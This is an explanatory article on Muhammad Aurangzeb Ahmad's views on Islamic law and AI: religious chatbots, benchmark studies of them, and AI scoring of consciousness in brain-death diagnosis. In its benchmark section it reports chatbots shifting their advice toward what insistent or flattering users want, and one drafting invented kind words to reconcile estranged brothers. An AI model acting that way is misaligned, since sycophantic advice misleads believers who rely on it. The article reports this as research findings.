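# Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad on Islamic Ethics and Artificial Intelligence

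## Who is Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, and what has he said about Islam and AI?

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who writes and speaks about what Islamic law and theology imply for artificial intelligence (AI). He grew up in Pakistan and received his doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2011. Much of his research concerns AI in medicine. His work on Islam is smaller and more scattered. It consists of essays for general readers since about 2016, some interviews and talks, and two papers from 2026. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) examines chatbots that answer religious questions. The other paper is about AI in the diagnosis of brain death.

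Ahmad recalls in an AI and Faith interview, *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, that he began reading about AI in the sixth grade, in the mid-1990s, because he was fascinated by questions such as why humans exist and how thought is possible. In *Science Fiction and the Civic Imagination*, the media scholar Jenkins (2017) introduced him as a senior data scientist at the shopping company Groupon who also held university posts in Washington and India. He then joined KenSci, a start-up that gave healthcare organisations predictions and explained how the model had reached them. While there, he organised and chaired a panel in Barcelona on fairness, accountability and transparency in national AI programmes, according to AI and Faith's *Building Cross-Faith Connections and Combatting Unfairness and Bias*.

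Ahmad now does research at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, including on how AI can help predict which patients with life-threatening conditions will survive. AI and Faith, a network that brings religious thought to the ethics of technology, lists him as a contributing fellow who joined in October 2019. Its profile, *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, lists his other fields as responsible AI, "algorithmic nudging" (software that steers people's choices through small prompts) and personality emulation. He has applied personality emulation to his own family.

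### The simulation of his father

Ahmad's father, Mushtaq Ahmad Mirza, died in 2013. During his father's illness, Ahmad was already thinking that his future children would never know their grandfather, he told the University of Minnesota for *CS&E Alum Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad Featured in Discover Magazine and PBS Documentary* (2025). After his oldest daughter was born in 2015, he started building a chatbot from his father's letters, texts, videos and recorded conversations, and he finished the first version in 2016. The children type questions, and it answers in their grandfather's manner. The University of Washington Bothell described the family project, called Grandpabot, in *Creating digital familial bonds after life*.

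The audio documentary *Insufficient Data* (2022), from Love and Radio, follows Ahmad as he works on the program. He feeds the material into learning algorithms, talks to the resulting program, adds data where it fails, and removes whatever doesn't fit his father's character. In one session the program gets stuck and answers every question with "All thanks to Allah". Ahmad then types that he has been to Friday prayers, and he gets back a question about whether he prayed for everyone and advice to forgive all who have wronged him. His father had given him that advice in the same words by phone every Friday.

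Ahmad calls simulations like this one memorials and says they should never take precedence over the living. As a reminder, he built the program to answer "I love you" with only a message that there is insufficient data. He also acknowledges that it imitates only the father he knew. He told the University of Washington Bothell that his much older siblings remember a strict South Asian father of the 1950s, while he grew up with a relaxed one. He fears that companion bots could be addictive and draw people away from real relationships. So far he has decided against archiving his own personality for his descendants.

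He offers no ruling on the status of such a simulation in Islam. The closest he comes is a guess, in the Love and Radio documentary, about how his mother would react. He says she might question its use because, for more traditional people, the dead are gone and "maybe you'll meet them in the next life." This describes an attitude among believers, not a position in law or theology. The opening scene of his essay on simulating the dead, published by the World Economic Forum in November 2017, doesn't address the religious question either. In it, someone has breakfast in a virtual environment with a spouse who died years ago, and the accompanying message is that people need to prepare for the future of death and grief before it arrives (Ahmad, 2017). A jurist would ask other questions, such as whether a family may attribute new sentences to a dead man and whether he would have had to agree.

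### How Islamic ethics judges a new technology

No single office in Islam can issue a ruling on a technology that binds all Muslims. Authority lies with the *ulama*, trained scholars who work from the Quran, which Muslims hold to be the word of God, and the *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Scholars grade each hadith from authentic to weak, partly by its *isnad*, the chain of named people who handed it down. Amaliah, a Muslim women's magazine, quotes the early scholar Muhammad ibn Sirin on the reason for this care: "look carefully from whom you take your religion."

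*Fiqh*, Islamic jurisprudence, is the human work of deriving rules from these texts. When the texts do not address something, as with every modern machine, a qualified jurist practises *ijtihad*, independent reasoning towards a ruling. The jurist first relies on doctors or engineers to understand what the new thing is and does, then looks for an older ruling whose underlying reason also applies to it. In worldly matters, most jurists presume that whatever no text forbids is allowed, so anyone who wants a prohibition must justify it. The result is a *fatwa*, a considered opinion on a question of law. Its persuasive force comes from the standing of the jurist (a *mufti*), and it is normally not binding in the way a court judgment is. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, adds that a mufti must fit the opinion to the society it addresses,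 and needs integrity and caution as well as learning. Two competent muftis may still disagree, and the tradition accepts such disagreement, *ikhtilaf*, as legitimate.

Blood transfusion is an example of this method. The Quran forbids consuming blood, and jurists have traditionally classed blood that has left the body as impure, so transfusion seems unlawful. But the same verse that lists blood among forbidden foods (2:173) excuses a person compelled by necessity, provided that person neither desires the forbidden thing nor goes beyond the need. Jurists generalised this into the maxim that necessity makes prohibited things permissible. In 1959 muftis permitted transfusion on that ground, since a patient who will die without blood is in the same position as a starving traveller. This argument does not make blood lawful in general, and it depends on the medical premise that no lawful remedy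 would work as well.

Jurists see particular rules as serving the *maqasid*, or objectives, of sharia, classically the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. *Maslaha*, meaning benefit or welfare, can also support a ruling where no text directly addresses the question. Transfusion was an easy case because it saves life and endangers little else. AI is harder because it has thousands of uses, almost all of which serve one objective while putting another at risk, and the list does not rank the objectives. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) draw on fiqh to guide the development of AI in advance, whereas the muftis of 1959 answered a question about a treatment that hospitals already used.

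The last group of concepts concerns who is responsible for the outcome. Humans are God's stewards of the earth (*khilafa*) and carry a trust (*amana*) that, according to the Quran (33:72), the heavens, the earth and the mountains declined and humanity accepted. Each sane adult bears *taklif*, moral and legal responsibility before God. A machine has no taklif as the term is ordinarily understood, so the people who build, sell and use it remain responsible for what it does. The surgeon Al Ghazal (2025) reaches a similar position from *niyyah* (intention), which he calls paramount in Islamic ethics. He says AI should aid human decisions and never replace them, because otherwise doctors would no longer be moral agents.

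### Citizen scoring and the recording angels

Ahmad's earliest relevant piece is an essay on citizen scoring for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily, from about 2016. Citizen scoring extends the idea of a credit score to conduct in general. A company or a state gathers data on what people do, turns it into a rating, and uses the rating to decide what to grant or refuse them. Ahmad begins with the Islamic belief that two angels accompany each person and record their deeds for the Day of Judgement. He says that corporations and governments will now do the judging.

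The comparison works well for the recording of deeds. In the Quran (50:17–18), one watcher sits on a person's right and one on the left, and no word escapes them. A phone and a bank card together come closer to that than any informer did. The comparison is much weaker for judgment, for reasons found in the Quran and hadith, whether or not Ahmad uses them. In the Islamic account, the angels keep the record and God judges, knowing what each person meant. According to one of the best-attested hadith, deeds depend on intentions. A scoring system has only the trace of the deed, which may show a missed payment but not that the money was spent on a funeral.

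God's record of people's deeds also works differently from the records companies use to score people. God counts a good deed tenfold and a bad one once (Quran 6:160), and repentance can turn bad deeds into good (25:70), whereas an old default stays on file until a company or a legislature decides to remove it. People read their own record on the Day of Judgement (17:14), while firms that score people often keep the formula secret. No soul bears another's burden (6:164), but a statistical model rates each person partly by how similar people have behaved. God's final verdict comes after death, too late to harm the person's life on earth. A low score can keep someone from getting a loan or a flat this year, and so contribute to a low score next year.

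These contrasts can be taken too far, because Islamic law allows people to judge on partial knowledge. No school of fiqh holds that human courts are illegitimate because judges cannot see into hearts. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet Muhammad describes deciding disputes on what he hears from the parties, and warns that the more eloquent one may mislead him. But a court tries a particular act, on evidence that the accused can contest, while a citizen score is a standing verdict on the whole person. The Quran also forbids believers to spy on one another (49:12), which counts against collecting the data even before anyone calculates a rating.

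Scoring may also spoil the goodness it is supposed to encourage. Muslim moralists praise the constant awareness that God is watching, because God sees motives, so a show of virtue gains nothing. They condemn *riya*, doing good in order to be seen. A system that rewards visible good conduct rewards riya. This seems a more serious religious objection to citizen scoring than the complaint that corporations have taken over God's role, and it would apply even if the score were accurate.

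### Fairness, the self-driving car and later talks

Ahmad gave an interview to Salaam Gateway (2018), a news service on the Islamic economy, which introduced it with a dilemma in which a self-driving car carrying a passenger is wavering in the rain and can only swerve left, towards an old grandmother, or right, towards a young child. In the interview, Ahmad says the time has come for an Islamic discussion of fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. In computer science, fairness means that a system's errors and burdens do not fall unjustly on some groups, accountability means that somebody answers for the results, and transparency means that the people affected can find out how a decision was made.

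The call for discussion doesn't settle whom the car should hit, and Islamic law has no ready ruling on the question. The protection of life covers the grandmother and the child equally. Around 1100, the jurist al-Ghazali considered whether passengers on a sinking ship could throw one of their number overboard to save the rest, and he ruled that they could not. His ruling forbids sacrificing one person to rescue others, but it gives no guidance on choosing between two victims. It is clearer in the legal tradition that the choice belongs to the engineers and managers who set the car's behaviour beforehand, since the car has no taklif. The swerving car is also an odd example for the three terms, because questions of fairness arise far more often in lending or hospital triage, where a model makes thousands of small decisions with no visible collision.

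Ahmad approached the subject from another side in a 2020 talk, of which Sinai and Synapses, an American organisation that connects religion and science, published a transcript. Its theme was science fiction from the Muslim world, which he had been collecting since about 2005, when he was an undergraduate and could find nothing written on it. He pointed to old precedents for AI. Alchemists associated with the name of Jabir ibn Hayyan, in the ninth century, hoped to create artificial life, which they called *takwin*. The engineer al-Jazari built a boat with four mechanical musicians, driven by water, which Ahmad describes as the first programmable automaton. (He dates it to a thousand years ago; al-Jazari completed his book of machines in 1206.)

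Such examples show that the idea of an artificial creature is not foreign to Muslim societies, but they do not show that jurists approved of it. Ahmad uses "Islamicate" for the cultural production of the Muslim world, which helps to distinguish it from what jurists approved. He also compared two imagined societies on other planets. In an Egyptian story from the Muslim Brotherhood, just rulers establish a moral order from above, while in a Turkish novel with Sufi roots, it grows from people who have embraced brotherhood. The contrast is relevant to citizen scoring, which tries to produce good conduct from above and by measurement, though Ahmad did not draw that connection in the talk. He said that good science fiction predicts the traffic jam, not just the automobile, and noted that the makers of Twitter had not foreseen its use to influence elections.

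An interview with him in the collection *Arab and Muslim Science Fiction* (2022) also covers AI ethics. Author Wars lists the interview as *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad* (2021). In November 2023 he recorded a 53-minute conversation at a Sinai and Synapses gathering, which was released in January 2024 as *A.I. and Islam with Muhammad Ahmad*, an episode of the podcast Down the Wormhole. The hosts' summary lists three topics: how Islamic ethics applies to AI, how people will deal with computers in future, and whether it is right to attempt "bringing a form of consciousness back to life". The quoted phrase is the hosts', and it does not fit well with his account of the father simulation in the Love and Radio documentary, where he says he has to remind himself that the conversation is not real.

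His most developed statement about chatbots outside the 2026 papers is in the abstract of *Doppelgängers*, a talk at the University of California, Davis. There he discusses the simulation of his father alongside a "Rabbi Bot" made with a religious authority and a chatbot that extends a character from a novel by Joan Slonczewski. Each draws on a limited body of text. Ahmad argues that a chatbot's apparent intimacy or authority results from ethical decisions about who may speak, under what constraints, and "with whose accountability," and is not a property of the system. He makes this argument in general terms, without appealing to Islamic law, but a Muslim jurist would recognise the demand for accountability, because a fatwa comes from a named mufti who must answer for it before God.

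## Can a chatbot give Islamic religious guidance?

Many Muslims now ask chatbots religious questions that they might once have taken to a mufti or looked up on a fatwa website. In his paper on these products, Ahmad uses the term *algorithmic religious authority* for the legitimacy people grant to computer systems that give religious guidance. The term describes how users regard a system, so a chatbot can gain this authority even if it gives bad answers.

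Ahmad names three grounds for traditional authority: the chain of transmission (*isnad*); the method of jurisprudence (*usul al-fiqh*), which governs how a jurist may get from a text to a ruling; and scholarly consensus (*ijma*), which marks the points that jurists regard as settled. A critic can challenge each of these by pointing to a weak link in the chain, a bad step in the reasoning, or a false claim of agreement. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Their answers come with no teacher or method that a critic could examine.

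Earlier media also let believers bypass the local scholar. Ahmad mentions the cassette sermons of the 1970s and the fatwa websites of the 1990s. Unlike a cassette, which replays what a particular preacher said, a chatbot composes a new reply for each user, and the reply can sound like a scholar's judgment on that user's case.

### Five ways to classify the products

The products differ a great deal, and Ahmad sorts them along five axes.

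| Axis | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | State-backed, commercial, or grassroots and open-source | The UAE Fatwa Council runs a state-backed chatbot; Ansari Chat publishes its code |
| Scope | Quran only, hadith, jurisprudence, or general guidance | HadithGPT searches and explains hadith |
| Authority posture | Educational with disclaimers, or similar to a fatwa | SheikhGPT adopts the persona of a scholar and offers rulings |
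| Technical grounding | Retrieval, extra training, or an undisclosed method | Ansari Chat retrieves passages from the Quran and hadith |
| Sectarian encoding | Sunni, Shia, Salafi, Sufi and others | WisQu serves Shia users |

Retrieval here means that the software searches a collection of texts and gives the passages it finds to the LLM, which writes an answer from them. The axes are useful because a product can be reassuring on one and worrying on another. For example, a chatbot that quotes only the Quran may still present its reading of a verse as a ruling.

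Ahmad says that HUMAIN Chat, a Saudi app and one of the paper's main examples, was developed under the King Abdulaziz Center for World Culture (Ithra), but this needs correction. In its launch announcement, HUMAIN (2025) presents the app as its own product and describes itself as a company of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It traces earlier versions of the underlying model to the National Center for AI, part of the Saudi data and AI authority, and does not mention Ithra. Arab News, in *Saudi-owned Arabic app HUMAIN Chat launches in Kingdom*, reports that the fund owns the whole company. Ahmad is still right to call the app state-backed, but an investment company that plans a global launch has different interests from a cultural centre.

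### How a fluent answer can mislead

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he must say the five daily prayers in congregation. The four Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) recognise one another as legitimate but disagree on this. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses the question as an example in its test of AI models. The Shafi'is consider congregational prayer a communal obligation, which is met if enough members of the community take part. The Malikis recommend it, and the Hanbalis consider it an individual duty. Hanafi jurists generally class it as an emphasised practice of the Prophet, though some call it a duty.

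Two made-up answers illustrate the problem. The first is typical of what worries Ahmad:

> Yes. Every Muslim man must pray in congregation. The Prophet said that a mosque's neighbour has no valid prayer except in the mosque.

The second tries to follow his recommendations:

> The Sunni schools differ on whether men must pray in congregation. Hanbali jurists consider it a duty for each man who is able, while the main Shafi'i view makes it a duty on the community as a whole. Maliki jurists recommend it, and Hanafi jurists strongly emphasise it, some to the point of duty. Those who consider it a personal duty cite a hadith in which the Prophet told a blind man to come if he could hear the call to prayer (Sahih Muslim 653, authentic). Those who do not can cite a hadith that ranks prayer in congregation twenty-seven degrees above prayer alone (Sahih al-Bukhari 645, authentic), which implies that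 prayer alone still counts. Both hadith are paraphrased here; the links give the Arabic and a named translation. "Duty" translates the technical term *fard*. This is general information and not a fatwa.

The first answer leaves out a legitimate disagreement. Ahmad attributes this to developers optimising most of these systems to give a single coherent response. A mufti may also give a single answer, but can say which school it comes from. If millions of users receive the same unlabelled opinion, it may become the norm while the other opinions survive only in books.

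The short answer also relies on a saying that hadith scholars generally grade as weak, but the answer's wording does not show this. Classical theory separates definitive evidence (*qati*) from presumptive evidence (*zanni*), and jurists often state how sure they are. An LLM can write an invented verse, a weak hadith and a respected but contested opinion in the same confident prose. A reader should reject the first, treat the second with caution and respect the third, but cannot tell them apart from the prose alone.

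Personalisation could make this worse over time. A system that learns what its user likes, and that its developers have tuned to keep people engaged, may keep returning views the user already holds. Ahmad contrasts this with traditional study, in which students must work through disagreement. But giving a Maliki user the Maliki rule is also personalisation, and a good mufti does it, so Ahmad's objection should be limited to the harmful kind, which fits the ruling to what the user wants to hear.

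The last problem is that it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Ahmad also wants people to be able to trace responsibility when hospitals use AI. When a mufti makes a mistake, colleagues can challenge the ruling. With a chatbot, a developer chose the model, a curator chose the texts and an institution may have lent its reputation, but none of them wrote the sentence that misled the user, so the user often has nobody to appeal to.

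General models have learned associations between Muslims and violence from their training text, and Ahmad recommends that developers test for this bias. A chatbot might, for example, answer the question about congregational prayer with a warning about extremism.

### What happens when researchers test the answers

Ahmad compares what the products disclose about their sources and features. He doesn't test their answers, so his account of the risks is an argument about how such systems work. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on parts of that argument.

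*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal works, which span seven Sunni and Shia schools and about 1,200 years. The models had to answer from memory, without retrieval. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers correct and a hallucination rate of 21.25%. (A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model has made up.) Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got only 30.96% right. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined to answer most often, declined fewer than 4% of the questions. This is good evidence for Ahmad's point that users receive no signal of uncertainty.

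However, the hallucination rate reported by Elmahjub and colleagues counts every incorrect answer, along with partly correct answers that contain invented detail, so a wrong "no" about whether a book discusses a topic counts the same as a fabricated ruling. The reference answers can also be wrong. One question asked which conditions Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the place of delivery, which the graders marked as invented because it was not among the six conditions on their list. But the *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, gives seven conditions, and the seventh is the place of delivery for goods that are costly to carry.

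The same study included 51 questions with a false assumption built in. One was about how a book from "the 20th-century CE Modern period" deals with contemporary problems, though its supposed author was a medieval jurist. After seeing a few worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted under 8% of the false assumptions, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. According to the abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but the detailed results show five. Ahmad does not discuss this failure separately, but it matters a great deal for religious guidance because people often bring a mufti a question that rests on a mistake, which the mufti must correct first.

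Chatbots look better on multiple-choice tests. Abdelaal and colleagues put 10,013 questions in Arabic on the Quran, hadith and Sunni jurisprudence to 26 models, whose average scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%. Recognising the right option is easier than writing an answer, so these scores are little guide to the quality of what a user would read. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, scored 99.3% on the Quran but only 82.9% on grading hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, which is the weakness Ahmad would predict. Even 82.9% may be too generous, because the "fabricated" items came from Arabic poems rather than from false hadith that have circulated.

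Abdelaal and colleagues also wrote 800 questions in which each option was correct for one of the four schools, to see which school each model preferred. After they corrected for the number of tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference. This seems inconsistent with their report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, which would be far outside chance over 800 questions. The format also forces the model to pick one school, so it can't show whether the model would otherwise have mentioned the others.

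Free-form answers address that question more directly. Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, collected them from people in Australia and the United Kingdom who used whichever chatbot they liked. The study is small and analysed five sets of five questions. The answers often named a famous hadith collection without giving the hadith's number, or reported scholarly views without naming a scholar. Rulings on music varied by product. DeepSeek leaned towards prohibition and sounded more certain, while ChatGPT and Gemini more often permitted music under conditions. But the question included an instruction to explain different opinions, so the answers don't show what the chatbots tell someone who doesn't know that opinions differ.

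*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's advice leaves a Muslim more or less inclined to act well. Its 140 everyday dilemmas are based on a thirteenth-century collection of hadith on virtue. In each one, the user asks for help and then pushes back, for example by insisting, flattering or misquoting a ruling. Two AI models scored the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent). When users had not said they were Muslim, Ansari scored +0.48 after the pushback, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it runs on, scored −0.26. Adding a one-page guide to good companionship to the user's message raised Gemini's score to +0.70, slightly above Ansari's score with the same guide.

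Insistence and personal appeals lowered Ansari's score the most, by about 0.6. This resembles Ahmad's worry about personalisation, though within a single conversation, because the advice moves towards what the user wants. The problem seems fixable, since adding one instruction to stay kind without changing the counsel raised Ansari's overall score from +0.48 to +0.84. The test cannot measure how Ansari handles juristic disagreement, because Kadous and Olsen chose a source that avoids disputed rulings.

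These studies do not test several of the risks Ahmad raises. They did not follow users for months to see whether users' range of views narrows. On anti-Muslim bias, Ahmad relies on a 2021 study of GPT-3, a model several generations old. Elmahjub and colleagues report that on FiqhQA, an earlier benchmark, GPT-4o answered 46% of questions correctly in English and 28% in Arabic. This gap hints that language matters, but it does not show whether religious terms change meaning in translation. Test questions also cannot determine who is responsible for a ruling.

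### Access, oversight and the Fiqh Academy

The case for these chatbots is that many people have no scholar to ask or can't read the books. Ahmad accepts that they can lower barriers of language, money and institutional access. Khan, the developer of QuranGPT, told Scientific American that some people want to be closer to their religion but will not spend the time to learn more about it. Hundreds of thousands of people have used his chatbot. For such users, a chatbot should be compared with what they would otherwise do, which may be to trust the first search result. The benchmarks compare models with reference answers, so they don't show whether a chatbot is better or worse than that alternative.

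Ahmad wants LLMs to assist scholars, not replace them. He proposes that boards of jurists advise developers, that somebody review each model update, and that scholars have a clear way to get errors corrected. Some jurists take a similar position. In a fatwa published by About Islam (2025), the scholar Ahmad Kutty allows AI as a tool for finding and checking information but says it cannot substitute for a reliable authority, because Islamic knowledge depends on isnad. UMK permits AI to support research for a fatwa, provided it never takes over the mufti's role.

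The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, considered AI at a meeting in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the development and use of AI as permissible by default, under six conditions. AI must have a lawful purpose and lawful results, bring benefit and prevent harm, not insult religions, protect information and rights, not threaten security, and be used honestly, with proper documentation and transparency. The last condition would support much of what Ahmad asks of developers.

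Elmahjub and colleagues attribute to the Academy the stricter position that qualified scholars must vet AI output on religious matters. The English text of the resolution does not include this requirement or give scholars any role in checking chatbots, though the Academy may have stated this position elsewhere.

### Would citations and scholars settle the question of authority?

A citation lets a reader check that a text exists, but it doesn't show that the text applies. In one of the dilemmas written by Kadous and Olsen, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each of them kind words that the other never said. Ansari cited a genuine hadith that allows a benevolent untruth to make peace, called the plan praiseworthy and wrote the messages. Kadous and Olsen consider this a serious misuse of the text. Yet some classical jurists took the permission to cover outright falsehood,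 while others took it to cover only ambiguous wording. Everyone in this dispute can cite the same hadith, so deciding what it permits takes juristic judgment. Scholars have not yet formally reviewed the benchmark's scenarios.

Citations are also least useful to the people who most need access to guidance. Someone who cannot read Arabic and has no teacher will struggle to check how a hadith has been used, but may trust an answer more because it has a reference number. In Ahmad's terms, that would increase algorithmic religious authority without improving the reasoning.

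Even when a chatbot labels the schools, the man who asked about congregational prayer has four positions and still has to decide what to do at noon. A mufti would ask which school he follows, whether he is ill and what hours he works. If the chatbot leaves the choice to him, he may take the easiest option. It could instead ask those questions and decide for him, but then it would be doing the mufti's job.

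A board of scholars can approve a system, but it cannot read every answer the system will write. Ahmad says such boards fit the tradition of scholarly consensus. That claims too much for a panel appointed by one company or ministry, since whoever picks the members also picks which opinions count as errors. A more limited design lets jurists take responsibility for each answer. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Saudi Arabia's fatwa robot uses only fatwas that scholars have already verified and connects the user to a live scholar when a question falls outside them. The drawback is that new and personal questions, for which people most need guidance, must still wait for a scholar.

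## What may AI decide about dying patients under Islamic law?

Ahmad's other 2026 paper, *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, is about declaring death in patients on a ventilator whose brains appear to have stopped working, and about AI systems that search for signs of consciousness a doctor at the bedside would miss. Unlike a wrong answer about prayer, which a mufti can correct the next day, a wrong declaration of death cannot be corrected once surgeons have removed the patient's heart.

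Ahmad's paper lists ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, in its footer, but it was probably a workshop paper. ICML's *The 6th Muslims in ML (MusIML) Workshop* (2026) welcomed research on problems relevant to Muslim communities and showed accepted papers as posters. Its reviewers did not know the authors' names, and it publishes no formal proceedings. The conference's entry for Ahmad's paper does not confirm the session.

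### Three positions on brain death

Doctors diagnose brain death when a patient is in an irreversible coma, has no brainstem reflexes and makes no attempt to breathe without the ventilator. The heart may keep beating for days. Muslim jurists agree that a person dies when the soul (*ruh*) leaves the body, but the Quran and hadith do not say which bodily signs mark its departure. Padela and Rashid (2022), in *Islamic Perspectives on Death by Neurologic Criteria*, sort the jurists' views on these signs into three groups.

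| Position | Is the patient dead? | May doctors withdraw life support? | May surgeons take vital organs? | A body with this view of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No, not until heartbeat and breathing stop | Yes | Not before the heart stops | Kuwait's religious affairs ministry, 1981 |
| Brain death is death | Yes | Yes | Yes | International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 1986 |
| Unstable life | For some purposes only | Yes | Jurists differ | Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, 1985 |

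Traditional jurists hold that no bodily sign reliably shows when the immaterial soul has left the body, so they wait to declare death until the body has begun to decay irreversibly. The Fiqh Academy accepts the loss of all brain function as death, provided that specialists find it irreversible and the brain has started to disintegrate. The concept of "unstable life" comes from homicide law, where it helped jurists assign guilt when the victim of an attack already had a possibly fatal wound. Jurists who apply it to brain death rule that doctors may stop treatment but that burial and inheritance must wait.

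Padela and Rashid report a near-consensus, at least among Sunni jurists, that doctors may withdraw life support from a brain-dead patient. The treatment cannot restore health and causes infections and pressure sores. The dispute over brain death therefore matters most for organ donation. Hussain, an anaesthetist in Manchester, calls the diagnosis a legal fiction that serves organ procurement in *The Death of Brain Death* (2026). He expects the diagnosis to lose its justification if laboratories or animals can one day supply the organs.

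Ahmad's paper covers only Sunni law. Among Shia authorities, Ali al-Sistani does not accept brain death as death, while Naser Makarem Shirazi accepts it for transplants but not for burial. Many observant Shia follow the rulings of one senior jurist, so a doctrine based on the decisions of Sunni councils would not settle the question for their families.

### How Ahmad weighs an 87% score

The search for hidden consciousness began with brain scans. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked an unresponsive woman to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded much as healthy volunteers' brains did. Newer systems look for subtler patterns, often in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Developers train a model on recordings from patients doctors have already diagnosed, and the model gives a probability for each new patient.

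In Ahmad's example, a system reports an 87% probability that a patient has irreversibly lost brain function and a 13% probability of residual activity. Jurists grade belief in categories and have no numerical scale for such a result. *Yaqin* is certainty, with no possibility of the contrary. *Zann ghalib* is dominant probability, where the contrary is so unlikely that a person may disregard it. *Shakk* is doubt between two equally likely possibilities, and *wahm* is conjecture, the less likely of two unequal possibilities.

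Ahmad ranks the score above doubt but below *bayyina*, the clear proof that facts with grave legal consequences require. He ranks it above doubt because independent evaluations reproduce such results and researchers have checked them against careful examinations of patients' behaviour. Developers have trained these systems mainly on European and North American patients, so error rates may differ elsewhere. Many of the models also produce scores that nobody can explain, and Ahmad holds that an Islamic legal process cannot adjudicate an unexplainable decision.

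The check against behaviour is weaker support than it sounds, because these systems are meant to find patients who are aware but cannot move, and a behavioural examination misses those patients. When a system reports awareness and the examination finds no sign of it, the examination cannot show which is right.

Ahmad draws a middle category from the treatment of DNA paternity tests. Islamic law normally attributes a child to the mother's husband, who can deny paternity through *li'an*, a procedure of solemn oaths. When DNA testing arrived, many jurists admitted it as *qarina*, circumstantial evidence that supports a finding without being clear proof. Ahmad suggests that jurists might admit consciousness scores in the same way.

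The DNA precedent shows that jurists can find a place for a new kind of evidence. In 2002 the Muslim World League's fiqh academy allowed DNA to settle cases such as babies mixed up in a hospital, but refused to let it override li'an. A modern paternity test is far more accurate than 87%, and the academy limited its use to protect lineage and the child's standing, not because it was unreliable. The DNA rulings therefore give little guidance on how much weight a much less accurate score deserves. Laboratories can also test DNA methods on families whose relationships they know, but nobody has an independent record of which silent patients were conscious.

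### Is 87% a dominant probability?

Ahmad says that dominant probability is enough for most legal purposes, so he needs a reason to exclude the 87%. Padela and Rashid's definition can support either accepting or excluding it. They first describe dominant probability as a preference for the likelier of two conclusions on the evidence, which 87% easily meets. They then add that the remaining possibility must be so unlikely that one can discard it. Here the remaining possibility is 13%, or about one patient in eight, and few doctors would discard a risk of that size before removing a heart.

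On the classical scale, if 87% is the stronger side, the other 13% is wahm. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which drew on Hanafi law, includes the maxim that mere supposition carries no weight. A defender of Ahmad could answer that the maxim concerns baseless fears, and that a reading from a tested instrument has a basis. This seems right, but then the classical grades alone do not decide the case.

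Ahmad's ranking also combines two questions that are better kept separate. Yaqin and zann describe how strongly a person is entitled to believe something, while bayyina concerns what a court accepts as proof. A judge who convicts on the word of two upright witnesses has bayyina in the usual sense but not certainty, since witnesses can lie. A score could therefore reach dominant probability and still not be admissible as clear proof. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim defined bayyina more broadly, as whatever makes the truth clear, and under his definition a reliable enough machine might not need a new category.

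Some writers would reject the score at any value short of 100%. *The moral code in Islam and organ donation in Western countries* (2014) holds that a diagnosis of death requires absolute certainty, partly because the Quran (15:99) uses the word yaqin (certainty) for death. But commentators usually explain that death is called "the certain" because it comes to everyone, which has no bearing on how sure a doctor must be. The article also cites a verse against conjecture (10:36), but that verse is about people who worship false gods. A better argument for strictness is the legal maxim that doubt does not remove certainty. The patient was certainly alive yesterday, so the law presumes life until strong evidence shows otherwise.

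### Does recording the 13% make withdrawal harder?

Under the rule of precaution (*ihtiyat*), a person in doubt should choose the more protective course. Ahmad argues that a vague clinical impression leaves room for the doctor's judgment and the guardian's authority, but the doctor must explain a 13% chance of awareness filed beside a death certificate. Engineers recommend that medical AI report its uncertainty to prevent false confidence. He says that doing so in this case may make it less permissible to withdraw treatment.

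Writing down the risk to the patient doesn't change the risk, but it does change what the doctor knows and must answer for. A number doesn't always count against withdrawal, because a system that reported a risk of 0.1% could reassure a family that had feared a much higher one.

The near-consensus on life support poses a more serious difficulty for Ahmad's argument. Traditional jurists already let doctors withdraw life support from patients the jurists consider alive, so a 13% doubt about whether the patient is dead does not remove that permission. Ahmad's argument still has force if the score casts doubt on the diagnosis itself, because the permission applies to patients who meet the criteria and have no hope of recovery. His argument applies much more directly to taking organs.

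Jurists have also exercised precaution without a numerical estimate of the doubt. In December 2018, the Fiqh Council of North America, a body of scholars from the United States and Canada, issued a fatwa on organ donation. Padela and Auda reproduce the text in *The Moral Status of Organ Donation and Transplantation Within Islamic Law*. The Council excludes brain death from its definition of death "based on caution (ihtiyat)" and permits donation after death only once heartbeat and breathing have stopped. Ahmad's paper reports the opposite position. The error matters to his argument because, years before any machine estimated the uncertainty as a percentage, the Council had already declined to rely on brain death due to disagreement among doctors and jurists.

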